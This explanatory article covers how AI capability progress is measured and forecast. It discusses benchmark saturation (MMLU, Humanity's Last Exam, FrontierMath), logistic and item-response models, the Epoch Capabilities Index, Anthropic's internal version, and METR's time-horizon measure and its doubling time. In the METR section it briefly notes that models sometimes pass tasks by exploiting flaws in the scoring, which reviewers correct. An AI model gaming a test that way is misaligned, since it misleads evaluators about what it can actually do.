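# Modelling AI capability progress across tasks and forecasting when benchmarks will be reached

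## What benchmarks measure and why single ones are poor guides to the future

Forecasts of AI capability estimate when AI models will be able to do tasks they now fail, or what score they will reach on a given test by a given date. Most of the evidence comes from benchmarks. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, which researchers use to compare AI models. The tasks may be exam questions, programming jobs or mathematical problems, and the score is usually the percentage that a model gets right. Some forecasts assume that capability rises gradually and that tasks become solvable one after another, roughly in order of difficulty. The history of a few tests shows why these forecasts need a statistical model and can't simply extend a straight line through past scores.

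### Three tests

MMLU (Massive Multitask Language Understanding), released in 2020, consists of multiple-choice questions on subjects from history to international law. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) reports that GPT-2 scored 32.4%, a little better than the 25% expected from guessing, and GPT-3 scored 43.9%. GPT-4 had reached 86.4% by 2023, and GPT-4.1 scored 90.2% in 2025. Scores then largely stopped rising, because about 6.5% of the questions contain errors and no model can score much above 93% without cheating. Since 2024, every frontier model (one that was the most capable, or close to it, when released) has scored between 88% and 93%, and differences that small may be noise. Researchers call a benchmark saturated when the best models score so close to its ceiling that it no longer separates them.

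Humanity's Last Exam (HLE), released in January 2025, is a much harder test of the same broad kind, with questions written by specialists. One asks how many paired tendons a certain small bone in hummingbirds supports. Phan, Gatti and colleagues (2025) report in *Humanity's Last Exam* that the organisers rejected questions that frontier models could answer. More than 70,000 attempts left about 13,000 questions, which expert reviewers cut to 2,500. This filter partly explains the low scores at launch (2.7% for GPT-4o, 8.0% for o1, 13.4% for o3-mini on the text-only questions), and Phan and colleagues warned against reading much into small changes near zero. They also thought it plausible that models would pass 50% by the end of 2025, which proved slightly early. Live Science's *Acing this new AI exam* (2026) puts the record at 48.4% on 12 February 2026, compared with about 90% for human experts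 in their own fields.

FrontierMath is a test of advanced mathematics from the research organisation Epoch AI. Our World in Data's *Share of FrontierMath problems solved correctly by AI models* (2026) reports that its main part has 300 problems, which can take experts hours or days. Another 50, called Tier 4, are harder still. Our World in Data also explains that a correct final answer earns one point and anything else, even a nearly complete solution, earns none. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4* reports an early result in which GPT-5 Pro solved six (13%) of the 48 Tier 4 problems that Epoch AI has not made public. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, reports that the best models' headline score on FrontierMath rose from 40% at the end of 2025 to 94% by September 2026.

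These tests are no longer open challenges. As of December 2026, MMLU has saturated, and the best models solve nearly all of FrontierMath's main part. Artificial Analysis, a firm that tests models, lists HLE under "legacy evaluations" on its method page, *Intelligence Benchmarking*, and includes HLE-Diamond, a 1,000-question test, in its current index. Saturation is common. Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues found high or very high saturation in 29 of 60 language benchmarks in *When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (2026).

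In mathematics, AI has also gone beyond tests with known answers. Todd reports that it seems to have solved a Millennium Prize problem, on the Navier–Stokes equations of fluid flow, in September 2026. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) contrasts formally verified progress on the same problem, and a reported computer-checked proof of the generalised Riemann hypothesis, with results on its own benchmark of 544 prompts that people find easy. For example, models from several companies miscount the coffee mugs in a picture that have no steam rising from them. The top five models answer 96% to 98% of the prompts correctly on a single try, but average only 86% when they have to succeed on every repeat and every close variant. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, report for the evaluation group METR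 that capabilities relevant to AI research are also getting harder to measure.

### Why one benchmark makes a poor trend line

A benchmark covers a limited range of difficulty. Models too weak for that range all score about the same, and so do models too strong for it. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) points out that the first GPT and GPT-2 would both get 0% on FrontierMath, although GPT-2 was far more capable. At the other end, o1 and o3 would both ace WinoGrande, an old test of common-sense reading.

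This makes the slope of a score chart misleading near both the top and the bottom of the scale. The MMLU score rose by 3.8 points between GPT-4 in 2023 and GPT-4.1 in 2025, so someone with only that chart could have concluded that progress had nearly stopped. Over the same two years, according to METR's measurements as Lee gives them, the length of programming task that OpenAI's best model could complete rose from about 4 minutes to about 40. Scores near the bottom can also make progress look too slow. Erdil (2025), in *What AI can currently do is not the story*, gives the examples of remote work and robotics, where models would do so badly on any good benchmark that a straight line might put saturation decades or even centuries away. He calls that clearly unreasonable because benchmark scores have repeatedly failed to follow straight lines.

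When a test saturates, researchers write a harder one, whose scores are in different units. HLE is harder than MMLU, but the percentages don't show how much harder, so scores on the two can't be joined into one trend. Second Thoughts' *Finally, A Way to Measure AI Progress; Everyone's Misreading It* notes that a chart of speech recognition scores from 2013 might have helped predict speech recognition in 2015, but it would not have shown that reading comprehension would take off after 2016.

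### Tasks passed one after another

The gradual picture places tasks and models on the same scale, tasks by difficulty and models by capability. A model nearly always succeeds at tasks far below its capability, nearly always fails at tasks far above it, and succeeds about half the time at tasks level with it. As newer models move up the scale, they go from nearly always failing a given task to sometimes succeeding to nearly always succeeding, and harder tasks go through the same change later.

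On this view, a benchmark is a cluster of tasks somewhere on the line. A model approaching the cluster from below solves only the few easiest tasks and scores a few per cent. Its score climbs fast once it reaches the point where most of the tasks lie. The last few tasks are further up, so the score then levels off, giving an S-shaped curve.

The picture does not explain why capability rises. More computing power, better data and better training methods matter only by how far they move a model up the line. The picture assumes that tasks come in roughly the same order for every model, and that models move up the line steadily enough for forecasters to project their progress. Either assumption could be false. The miscounted coffee mugs are evidence against a common order, since models of the same generation prove theorems.

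The usual formula for the S-curve is the logistic function. If p is the share of tasks that a model gets right, the odds of success are p/(1 − p). The log-odds, x, are the natural logarithm of those odds, so p = 1/(1 + e^(−x)). Ho and colleagues assume such a curve for each benchmark, with x proportional to the model's capability minus the benchmark's difficulty. When the two are equal, the expected score is 50%.

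| Log-odds | Odds of success | Score | Score after one more unit of log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| −4 | 1 to 55 | 2% | 5% |
| −2 | 1 to 7.4 | 12% | 27% |
| 0 | 1 to 1 | 50% | 73% |
| 2 | 7.4 to 1 | 88% | 95% |
| 4 | 55 to 1 | 98% | 99% |

A one-unit increase in log-odds raises a score by 23 percentage points in the middle of the range but by about one near the top. Todd, looking back on forecasts that had proved too slow, says he had not fully appreciated this. He writes that a rise from 2% to 4% is as large a step as one from 10% to 20%, but he had treated it like one from 10% to 12%. In log-odds the three steps are 0.71, 0.81 and 0.20, so he is about right.

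Scores on real tests need correcting at both ends. On MMLU, random guessing gets 25%, and faulty questions put the ceiling at about 93.5%. Rescaling that range to 0–100% places GPT-3 at 28%, GPT-4 at 90% and GPT-4.1 at 95%, or −1.0, 2.2 and 3.0 in log-odds. The two years after GPT-4, which look flat in the raw scores, now show a gain of 0.8, which is small but not negligible. I would not put much weight on the exact figure, because log-odds near either end of a benchmark depend heavily on where one thinks the end is. With a ceiling of 91%, for example, GPT-4.1 would come out at 4.4 instead of 3.0.

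### Sudden arrival and barriers

Some researchers hold that abilities arrive suddenly. In 2022 Wei and colleagues used the name "emergent abilities" for those that small models lack and that appear once models pass a certain size. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) explains that performance is random below that size and far better than random above it. If progress generally works like this, the jumps can't be predicted from past scores. Schaeffer and colleagues replied in 2023 that the jumps come from the scoring. For example, a sum with a ten-digit answer might earn a point only if all ten digits are right. A model that gets each digit right half the time, independently of the others, then scores 0.1%. At 80% per digit it scores 11%, at 90% it scores 35%, and at 99% it scores 90%. Steady improvement on digits therefore produces scores that stay near zero for a long time and then rise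 sharply. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) gives the simplest version of this argument. A hidden score rises smoothly with the logarithm of a model's size, and the reported result changes from 0 to 1 when the hidden score crosses a pass mark.

The scoring does not explain every case. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) reports results on MMLU and another exam benchmark, C-Eval, measured by the probability that a model assigned to the correct answer. That measure has no pass mark, yet it improved markedly only after the training loss (the model's error in predicting text) had fallen below a threshold. *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025) lists other tasks, including modular arithmetic, as problems for Schaeffer's explanation. The dispute matters a good deal for a single task, or for a test that every current model fails,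 but less for a benchmark that pools hundreds of tasks, because jumps at different points average out into gradual improvement.

Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues (2026), in *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides*, treat sudden and gradual progress as two ends of a continuum and ask where ordinary work falls. They gave 41 language models text-based tasks from more than 6,000 entries in a US government catalogue of occupations. People with experience of the job then judged whether a manager would accept the result without edits. Success fell only slightly as tasks got longer, and newer models did better on short and long tasks alike. Making a task ten times as long lowered the log-odds of success by 0.27, which takes a 60% success rate down to about 53%. If progress came in crashing waves, success would drop steeply with task length, and each new model would suddenly bring a narrow band of longer tasks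 within reach.

This is decent evidence for gradual progress, but Mertens and colleagues kept only tasks on which GPT-4 estimated that a language model would cut the time needed by at least 10%. That leaves out much of the work where capability could still arrive suddenly. The shallow drop in success on longer tasks may also partly reflect that length is a weak guide to difficulty in office work. In about half of the job families, they found no statistically significant link between length and success.

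Others expect progress to hit a barrier. One argument is that errors compound. If a task has 100 steps and a model gets each right 99% of the time, it finishes the whole task without error only 37% of the time, and longer tasks look out of reach. But at 99.9% per step, the figure is 90%. Compounding errors therefore create a barrier only if reliability per step stops improving. Otherwise, success on the whole task rises along a steep S-curve. Erdil points to an earlier predicted barrier, from a 2013 economics paper in which Frey and Osborne tied what computers could do to what programmers could write down as rules. Deep learning overturned that within a decade. Erdil still thinks extrapolation works tolerably for tasks that models can already do a little, but badly for those they cannot do at all, where he expects new abilities to appear abruptly.

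### What a forecast needs

Forecasting gradual progress requires a scale for measuring models, a trend on that scale, and a target on the same scale. Suppose that the log-odds of success on a benchmark rise by two units a year, and that the best score has risen from 2% to 12% over the past year. Extrapolating the percentage score linearly, at ten points a year, puts a score of 88% about seven and a half years away, whereas extrapolating the log-odds puts it two years away.

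Log-odds on a single benchmark are still a poor scale for measuring progress. The corrected MMLU score rose by 3.1 units from GPT-3 to GPT-4, over nearly three years. The FrontierMath score rose by 3.2 units, from 40% to 94%, in about nine months. Progress may have sped up, or the FrontierMath problems may be closer together in difficulty than MMLU's, so that models get through them faster. Neither chart can show which explanation is right. That requires a scale that many tests share, such as the Epoch Capabilities Index, which builds on the method of Ho and colleagues, or a measure from outside the tests, such as the time a task takes a skilled person.

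The target benchmark is also hard to place on the scale until a model solves part of it. A benchmark's position is fairly definite when some models score 20% and others 60%. But if every model scores zero, the benchmark lies somewhere above them all, and the scores put no upper limit on how far above.

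## Placing models and benchmarks on one scale

A shared scale is possible because many models have taken more than one test. If several models score about 90% on one benchmark and 10% on another, the second is harder, and the scores give an idea of how much harder. Ho and colleagues, who work at Epoch AI and Google DeepMind, built a statistical model on this idea in December 2025. They compared it to the Rosetta Stone because it translates between benchmarks. It consists of one equation:

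score(m, b) = σ(α_b(C_m − D_b))

Here score(m, b) is the predicted score, from 0 to 1, of AI model m on benchmark b. C_m is the model's capability score and D_b is the benchmark's difficulty, both on the same scale. Epoch AI likens them to the Elo ratings of chess players and chess puzzles. The slope, α_b, sets how quickly the expected score on the benchmark rises with capability. The logistic function, σ, turns log-odds into a score.

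The log-odds of success equal the slope times the gap between capability and difficulty. If the slope is 2, a model one unit above the benchmark gets 88% and a model one unit below gets 12%. If the slope is 4, the same two models get 98% and 2%.

The equation gives each model one capability score for all tests, which is a strong assumption. Ho and colleagues say it is false, but they adopted it to see how well the simplest version would work. The equation contains no dates or information about computing power, so it did not assume the steady rise over time that they found in the estimated capability of the best models.

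### Why a benchmark's curve is gradual

A benchmark's scores can roughly follow an S-curve even if models don't master each task gradually. Suppose each task has a capability threshold, below which a model always fails it and above which a model always solves it. Take a benchmark of ten such tasks, with thresholds at 119, 127, 132, 136, 139, 141, 144, 148, 153 and 161 on some capability scale. The table compares its scores with a logistic curve of difficulty 140 and slope 0.14.

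| Model's capability | Tasks solved | Score | Logistic curve |
|---|---|---|---|
| 125 | 1 | 10% | 11% |
| 130 | 2 | 20% | 20% |
| 135 | 3 | 30% | 33% |
| 140 | 5 | 50% | 50% |
| 145 | 7 | 70% | 67% |
| 150 | 8 | 80% | 80% |
| 155 | 9 | 90% | 89% |

The curve is gradual only because the tasks differ in difficulty, and it looks logistic because most of them are near the middle. The equation would hold exactly if there were many tasks and their difficulties followed a logistic distribution (a bell shape with slightly heavier tails than the normal curve). The standard deviation of the difficulties would then be about 1.8 divided by the slope, or 13 points in this example.

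Epoch AI's *Methodology* gives WeirdML, a set of unusual machine-learning problems, and ARC-AGI, a set of puzzles on coloured grids, the same difficulty of 145.4 on its index. The slope is 0.08 for WeirdML and 0.21 for ARC-AGI, so a model needs to gain about 35 points to go from 20% to 80% on WeirdML but only about 13 on ARC-AGI. The formula above gives a standard deviation of about 23 points for the difficulties of WeirdML's tasks and about 9 for ARC-AGI's.

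Those figures are upper limits, because models don't always go abruptly from failing a task to solving it as they become more capable. A model may solve the same problem on one try and fail it on the next, which also flattens the benchmark's curve. A low slope can therefore mean that the tasks vary widely in difficulty or that success on each one is partly random, and average scores can't distinguish these two explanations.

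### The data and the fit

Ho and colleagues took their scores from Epoch AI's collection of benchmark results. Epoch AI ran some of the tests itself with a consistent set-up, including FrontierMath and GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science questions). The rest, including the MMLU scores, came from outside sources, which often used different prompts and tools for different models. Where a model had several scores from different set-ups, Ho and colleagues kept the highest.

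The main analysis excludes models with results on three or fewer benchmarks and uses only data from 2023 onwards. That leaves 179 models, 38 benchmarks and 1,324 scores. A complete table would have 6,802 scores, so about four fifths are missing. Filling the gaps would have meant running thousands of tests, some of them on models that are no longer available. The equation can still be fitted as long as enough models have scores on several benchmarks to connect them.

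The fitting program starts with every capability and difficulty at 0 and every slope at 1. It then adjusts them all together to minimise the sum of the squared differences between predicted and actual scores. This method, called least squares, counts an error of 20 percentage points four times as much as an error of 10. Ho and colleagues added L2 regularisation, a penalty on the squared values of the parameters, with a strength of 0.1. Without such a penalty, a benchmark on which every model scored zero would have no best estimate of difficulty, because a higher value would always fit slightly better. The calculation takes a few seconds.

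### Choosing a zero and a unit

The scores alone don't determine where zero lies on the scale or how large its units are. Adding 5 to every capability and every difficulty leaves the gaps between them, and therefore the predictions, unchanged. Halving every capability and difficulty while doubling every slope also changes no predictions, since kα × (C/k − D/k) = α(C − D) for any k other than zero. Statisticians call this an identifiability problem. Many sets of parameters fit the data equally well, so the modeller has to choose one by convention.

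Ho and colleagues fixed the difficulty of WinoGrande, a test of common-sense reading, at 0 and its slope at 1, so a one-unit gain in capability raises the log-odds of success on WinoGrande by one. On this scale, GPT-4 is at 1.60, GPT-4o at 1.77, Claude 3.5 Sonnet (June 2024) at 1.81 and GPT-5 (high) at 2.65. Fixing these two values leaves 253 parameters to estimate: 179 capabilities, 37 difficulties and 37 slopes.

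Ratios of these numbers are meaningless, as with temperatures in Celsius, because the zero is arbitrarily set at WinoGrande's position. GPT-5's score is 1.66 times GPT-4's, but that doesn't make it 1.66 times as capable. Ratios of gaps don't depend on the choice of zero or unit, so the step from GPT-4 to GPT-5 is always about six times the step from GPT-4 to GPT-4o. Ho and colleagues tried other benchmarks as the anchor, and the estimates changed very little.

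Anchoring the scale to one benchmark works only if shared tests or models connect all the results. If half of the models had taken one group of tests and the other half a separate group, each half would have its own arbitrary zero and unit. Fixing WinoGrande would set them for only one half.

### Three models and two tests

We can compare two models that haven't taken the same test. In an invented example, models P and Q take a test called Easy, and models Q and R take a test called Hard. Easy is the anchor, with difficulty 0 and slope 1. We assume for now that Hard has a slope of 2.

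| Model | Score on Easy | Score on Hard | Estimated capability |
|---|---|---|---|
| P | 27% | no result | −1 |
| Q | 88% | 12% | 2 |
| R | no result | 73% | 3.5 |

P's 27% on Easy is −1 in log-odds, and because Easy has difficulty 0 and slope 1, P's capability is −1. Q's 88% on Easy is 2 in log-odds, so Q's capability is 2. Q's 12% on Hard is −2 in log-odds. Dividing by the slope of 2 puts Q one unit below Hard, so Hard's difficulty is 3. R's 73% on Hard is 1 in log-odds, which puts R half a unit above Hard, at 3.5. R is therefore 4.5 units more capable than P. The equation also predicts the missing results, with R scoring 97% on Easy and P about 0.03% on Hard.

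The estimated gap between P and R depends heavily on the slope assumed for Hard. If Hard had a slope of 1, Q would be two units below it, Hard would be at 4 and R at 5, and the gap would be 6 units instead of 4.5. The four scores fit both cases, because there are five numbers to estimate (three capabilities, and Hard's difficulty and slope). A fourth model that took both tests would settle which slope is right. If it scored 95% on Easy, which puts it at about 3, and 50% on Hard, then Hard's difficulty would also be about 3, and Q's result would imply a slope of about 2. One shared model can show that a new test is harder, but estimating the test's difficulty and slope takes at least two shared models with different capabilities.

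Errors also pass along the chain. If Q was lucky on Easy and its true level was 82%, Q would be at 1.5 instead of 2, and Hard and R would both move down by half a unit. The full data set has many links, which reduces this problem, but some are weak. In an early table from Epoch AI, GPT-4o mini scores 91% on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, and 7% on OTIS Mock AIME, a much harder practice competition. That model links the two tests only through scores near the ends of their curves, where a change of two or three percentage points moves the estimate a lot. Benchmarks of intermediate difficulty make better links, and a long scale needs a steady supply of them.

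### How well one number predicts scores

Ho and colleagues checked the fit with R², the share of the variation in scores that the predictions account for. The average R² was 0.71 on benchmarks with more than 25 scores and 0.81 on those with more than 40. In a comparison of curve shapes, the S-curve had an R² of 0.86 across all the scores and a mean squared error of 0.0098, or a typical error of about ten percentage points.

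The fit is good for such a simple model, though R² somewhat overstates it. The data include both weak and strong models, and almost any sensible ranking would explain much of the difference between them. There are also only about five scores per parameter. An error of ten points matters little when comparing GPT-4 with GPT-5, but is too large to rank two models released in the same month.

Some of the prediction errors differ by developer. On SWE-bench Verified, which tests whether models can fix real software bugs, Claude Sonnet 4.5 did better than predicted and Gemini 2.0 Flash did worse. On GeoBench, an image-based geography test, several Claude models did worse than predicted and Gemini models did better. Ho and colleagues took this as weak evidence that developers concentrate on different skills. A related analysis of Epoch AI's data found a second component, nicknamed "Claudiness",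 that a single capability score leaves out.

The exact shape of the curve seems to matter less. Ho and colleagues also fitted a straight line cut off at 0% and 100%. It had an R² of 0.87 and did about as well as the logistic curve in cross-validation, which tests predictions of scores left out of the fit. The data therefore support a shape with a floor, a rise and a ceiling, but not the logistic curve in particular. The two shapes differ most near the ceiling, where the straight line reaches 100% at a definite capability but the logistic curve only approaches it.

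### Weak points in the estimates

When nearly all the scores lie on the flat part of the curve near zero, a benchmark's estimated difficulty depends heavily on its slope. Suppose the best model has a capability of 2.5 and scores 2%, or −3.9 in log-odds. The benchmark's difficulty is then about 3.5 if the slope is 4, and about 4.4 if the slope is 2. Ho and colleagues estimate that the frontier moves at roughly 0.55 units a year, so the difference between these two difficulties equals more than a year and a half of progress.

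Ho and colleagues think that their method probably overestimates the difficulty of such benchmarks. Least squares helps explain the direction of the error. Predicting 0% for a model that scored 2% adds 0.0004 to the sum of squared errors, while predicting 12% adds 0.01, 25 times as much. A difficulty estimate that is much too high therefore barely worsens the fit, while one that is too low soon worsens it noticeably. Forecasts based on these difficulties will tend to give dates that are too late for success on the newest benchmarks.

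The weighting of the benchmarks is also partly arbitrary. The least-squares fit gives every benchmark score equal weight, so splitting a benchmark into two similar halves and entering both would roughly double its influence, without any model answering a new question. Scores also get equal weight regardless of how many problems the benchmark has, although scores on small benchmarks are less reliable. MMLU has about 16,000 questions, and chance moves a score on it by less than half a percentage point. On the 48 non-public problems of FrontierMath's Tier 4, chance moves a score of 13% by about five points in either direction. Ho and colleagues add that their selection of benchmarks probably leans towards mathematics and reasoning, so these skills count for more in the capability score than they would in a sample of ordinary work.

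### Using individual questions

These problems come partly from using averages. Ho and colleagues borrowed their equation from item response theory, a branch of educational statistics that normally works with individual questions. It estimates test-takers' ability and questions' difficulty together, so that pupils who sat different exams can be compared. In its common two-parameter form, the probability that model m answers question i correctly is σ(a_i(θ_m − b_i)), where θ_m is the model's ability, b_i is the question's difficulty and a_i is its slope, which this field calls discrimination. This is Ho and colleagues' formula with a question in place of a benchmark. A three-parameter version adds a floor for lucky guesses.

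Question-level data contain information that average scores leave out. Two models may both score 50% by solving the same half of a test or by solving opposite halves, and only the first result fits the idea that tasks have a common order of difficulty. The data can also reveal faulty questions, since the answer key may well be wrong if weak models tend to get a question right and strong ones get it wrong. *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory* (2026) uses item response theory to check benchmarks, and *Joint Estimation of Abilities and Item Parameters for Large Language Models* (2026) extends the theory to cover responses given as probabilities as well as right-or-wrong answers. Other researchers have used it to estimate a model's score from a small selection of questions.

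The main drawback of modelling individual answers is the amount of data needed. For many benchmarks, researchers publish only the total score. Even where individual answers are available, a two-parameter model of MMLU has about 32,000 question parameters, while Ho and colleagues' method has two for the whole benchmark. Data from a few dozen AI models isn't enough to estimate so many parameters without strong assumptions. Ho and colleagues chose averages because they wanted to cover many kinds of task and a wide range of difficulty. That seems the right choice for measuring progress over several years, since a precise fit to a few tests would be of little use once the best models had saturated them.

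Working with questions would solve the splitting problem, because dividing a benchmark in two doesn't change the answers. But the weighting would still not be neutral, because a test with 16,000 questions would far outweigh one with 50 if every answer counted equally. Someone would still have to decide how much each kind of task should matter.

### The Epoch Capabilities Index

The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) is the continuously updated version of this method. It combines 41 benchmarks, according to Epoch AI's *Overview*. Epoch AI stretches and shifts the scale so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet is at 130 and GPT-5 is at 150. This gives the numbers a convenient size and doesn't affect the fit.

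In the Rosetta Stone estimates, for example, Claude 3.5 Sonnet is at 1.81 and GPT-5 (high) is at 2.65. The difference of 0.84 units corresponds to about 20 ECI points, so one unit is about 24 points. (The official anchor is GPT-5 at its medium setting, but the two settings have nearly the same score.) GPT-4 is 0.21 units below Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which puts it at about 125 ECI points, close to the 125.7 in Epoch AI's early table. Slopes shrink by the same factor, so WinoGrande's slope of 1 becomes about 0.04 per ECI point.

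Epoch AI has since replaced least squares with a Bayesian model, which produces a range of plausible values for each parameter instead of a single best one. *Updating the ECI methodology to use a Bayesian model* (Barry, 2026) gives better-justified estimates of uncertainty as one reason for the change. The published ECI is the average of that range, with an interval that has a 90% probability of containing the true value if the Bayesian model's assumptions hold. During the fit, the difficulties must sum to zero and the slopes must have a geometric mean of 1. These constraints fix the scale, as WinoGrande did before. Epoch AI then rescales the results so that the two anchor models score exactly 130 and 150. Those two scores therefore have no uncertainty, and every other model's interval describes its position relative to them.

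The new version also deals with some of the weak points. It estimates a separate noise level for each benchmark, so erratic tests count for less. It also treats random errors as smaller near 0% and 100% than in the middle. For instance, if a benchmark's scores typically vary by 10 points around an expected 50%, they vary by only about 3 points around an expected 2%. Low scores therefore carry more information than under least squares, although they still can't determine a benchmark's slope by themselves. To qualify, models now need at least four scores that fall between 10% and 90% after an adjustment for guessing and similar limits. Splitting a benchmark in two would still give it extra weight.

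An ECI value can be interpreted only through the benchmark scores it predicts. Jaeho Lee, in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, reports an ECI of 166 for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. With the difficulties and slopes given above, a model at 166 should score about 99% on ARC-AGI and 84% on WeirdML. The equation assigns both benchmarks the same difficulty, but only WeirdML can still distinguish between models at this level.

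Small differences in ECI deserve little attention. Epoch AI refits the whole model when new results arrive, so a model's score can change even if nobody has tested it again. Lee put Claude Fable 5.1 at 164, whereas Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, put it at 166 in October. In Epoch AI's early table, GPT-5 scored 150.0 on its medium setting and 149.6 on high, although the high setting did better on both maths tests listed.

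### Anthropic's internal version

Anthropic introduced its own version of the ECI, the Anthropic ECI (AECI), in the system card for Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026. The company adapted Epoch AI's code and used data on about 300 models, most of them from Epoch AI's public collection, and hundreds of benchmarks, most of them internal. Anthropic uses the AECI mainly to check whether progress at the company is speeding up. In July 2026 it reported scores of 162.1 for Claude Opus 5 (95% interval 158.0 to 167.3) and 161.3 for Claude Mythos 5 (157.3 to 165.4), and called the two statistically indistinguishable.

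Anthropic warns against comparing AECI values with ECI values, even though both scales put Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130. The shared anchor fixes only that point, and the other models' positions depend on which benchmarks are in the fit. Only a small number of shared models and tests connect Anthropic's internal results to the public ones, much as the comparison between P and R depended on Q. GPT-6 Astra's ECI of 166 is therefore not evidence that it is more capable than Claude Opus 5, which has an AECI of 162.

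The AECI intervals come from refitting the model 100 times, each time on a random 80% of the benchmarks. They are probably too narrow. For a simple average, results from random 80% subsamples vary only about half as much as results from new samples would. The intervals also can't account for kinds of task missing from the collection.

Anthropic says the bottleneck is the supply of hard tests. Most of the benchmarks in its fit were below Claude Mythos Preview's level, which left few that could help estimate the model's score precisely. Adding more tests of the same difficulty would do little to narrow the range, because the curve is flat again at the top.

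## Measuring difficulty by how long a task takes people

Measuring a task's difficulty by how long it takes people gives a scale that doesn't depend on which benchmarks are included in a fit. A task that takes a skilled programmer four hours still takes four hours whichever AI models attempt it. The evaluation group METR uses this scale for its best-known measure, the time horizon. A model's time horizon is the length of task, in skilled-human working time, that it completes at a stated success rate, usually 50%. This differs from the time the model itself spends working. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* notes that AI agents are typically several times faster than people on tasks they complete successfully.

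### From timed tasks to a time horizon

METR's tasks come mainly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. Each has written instructions and a program that checks the result. The January 2026 version of the suite had 228 tasks: 66 very short ones, 157 longer ones from a collection called HCAST, and five research-engineering tasks from another called RE-Bench. The tasks take a person anywhere from about a second to more than 20 hours.

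METR first pays people to do the tasks and times them. These people have about five years of relevant experience on average, and they generally get the same instructions and tools as the models. METR then takes the geometric mean of the successful times. If one person needs one hour and another needs four, the geometric mean is two hours, compared with an ordinary average of two and a half. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) reports that METR typically had about four attempts per task. For 29% of the tasks, METR had no valid human time, often because too few people succeeded, so it used an expert's value instead.

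Next, each AI model attempts every task several times inside a program that gives it tools and carries out its commands. The checking program marks each attempt as a pass or a fail. Reviewers look for passes the model got by exploiting a flaw in the scoring, and correct them.

METR then fits a curve to the results. METR (2026), in a March note by Alexander Barry on modelling assumptions, gives the equation, which in natural logarithms is:

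p = σ(β(ln h − ln t))

Here p is the probability that the model completes a task, t is the human time for that task, h is the model's 50% horizon and β is the slope. The equation has the same form as Ho and colleagues' equation for benchmarks, with ln h as the capability and ln t as the difficulty. Ho and colleagues had to estimate difficulty from the models' scores, whereas METR takes it from the human times. Using human times gives the scale a natural unit, but requires assuming that every doubling of human time makes a task harder by the same amount.

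The fitting program chooses the h and β that make the observed passes and failures most likely. It gives less weight to each task in a large family of similar tasks, and it fits each AI model separately. The same curve gives the 80% horizon, which is h × (1/4)^(1/β). For example, a model with a 50% horizon of one hour and a slope β of 0.6 should complete 70% of 15-minute tasks and 30% of four-hour tasks, and its 80% horizon is six minutes.

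A model with a 50% success rate on tasks of a given length can succeed consistently on some of them and fail consistently on others. In METR's analysis of tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Nguyen and Fithian found the same pattern across METR's data. In 83% of model-task pairs, every attempt had the same result. The figure would have been about 60% if attempts had been independent and the odds of success had depended only on how long the task takes people.

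### The doubling time and its revisions

METR published its first results in March 2025. The best models' 50% horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019, growing by a factor of about 3.3 a year. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, then the leading model, had a horizon of about an hour.

In January 2026 METR released a revised version, Time Horizon 1.1. It added 73 tasks, removed 15 and changed 53, mostly because their descriptions were confusing or their scoring was faulty. The number of tasks of eight hours or more rose from 14 to 31. METR re-estimated 14 models, including these five:

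| Model | 50% horizon, first suite | 50% horizon, Time Horizon 1.1 | Interval for the new estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (March 2023) | 5.4 min | 3.5 min | 1.6 to 6.9 min |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 56 min | 60 min | 32 to 106 min |
| o3 | 94 min | 121 min | 74 to 201 min |
| GPT-5 | 138 min | 214 min | 117 to 480 min |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 289 min | 320 min | 170 to 729 min |

With the new tasks, estimated horizons fell for older models and rose for newer ones, so the trend became steeper. The doubling time fell from 165 days to 131 for models released since 2023, and from 109 days to 89 for those released since 2024. It stayed at 196 days for the whole period since 2019, but this is weak confirmation of the earlier figure because METR reused the old estimates for the earliest models. METR thinks the new tasks probably have a slightly different mix of difficulties, as it had no strict rule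 for selecting them. The choice of tasks alone can therefore change the estimated doubling time by about a fifth.

In March 2026 METR made another correction, removing a penalty in its fitting program that had made all the curves slightly too shallow. This lowered the 50% horizons of recent models by up to 20%. In May METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview to its chart and warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with the existing tasks.

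The update of November 2026 therefore needed harder tasks. Kinniment and colleagues report that the horizon now doubles about every 3.6 months, or roughly tenfold a year. Public models reach horizons of up to 27 hours on a new set of verifiable tasks, whose results can be checked quickly and automatically. METR also tried tasks that depend more on judgement. Models remain weaker on these, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). The shorter doubling time raises the question of whether AI is speeding up its own development, which METR examined at one company in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026).

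Two points allow a rough check. Going from one hour in early 2025 to 27 hours in November 2026 takes about 4.8 doublings in some 20 months, or a little over four months per doubling. That is somewhat slower than METR's 3.6 months, but the two horizons come from different tasks, and METR's figure comes from a fit to many models.

Kinniment and colleagues also tested how much their results depended on their choices. Doubling times changed by less than 10%, while the horizons of individual models changed by a factor of up to 2.3. Doubling times changed less because an assumption that doubles every model's horizon moves each point on the chart up by one doubling and leaves the slope of the trend the same. Only errors that affect old and new models differently change the doubling time. An error of a factor of 2.3 in the current horizon would shift the forecast date of a particular milestone by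 1.2 doublings, or about four months at the current pace.

### Why the longest horizons are so uncertain

METR's central estimate for Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, was just under 12 hours, and Lee gives an interval of 5 to 66 hours. To find the 50% point accurately, METR needs some tasks that the model usually passes and some that it usually fails. It had too few tasks that Opus 4.6 usually fails.

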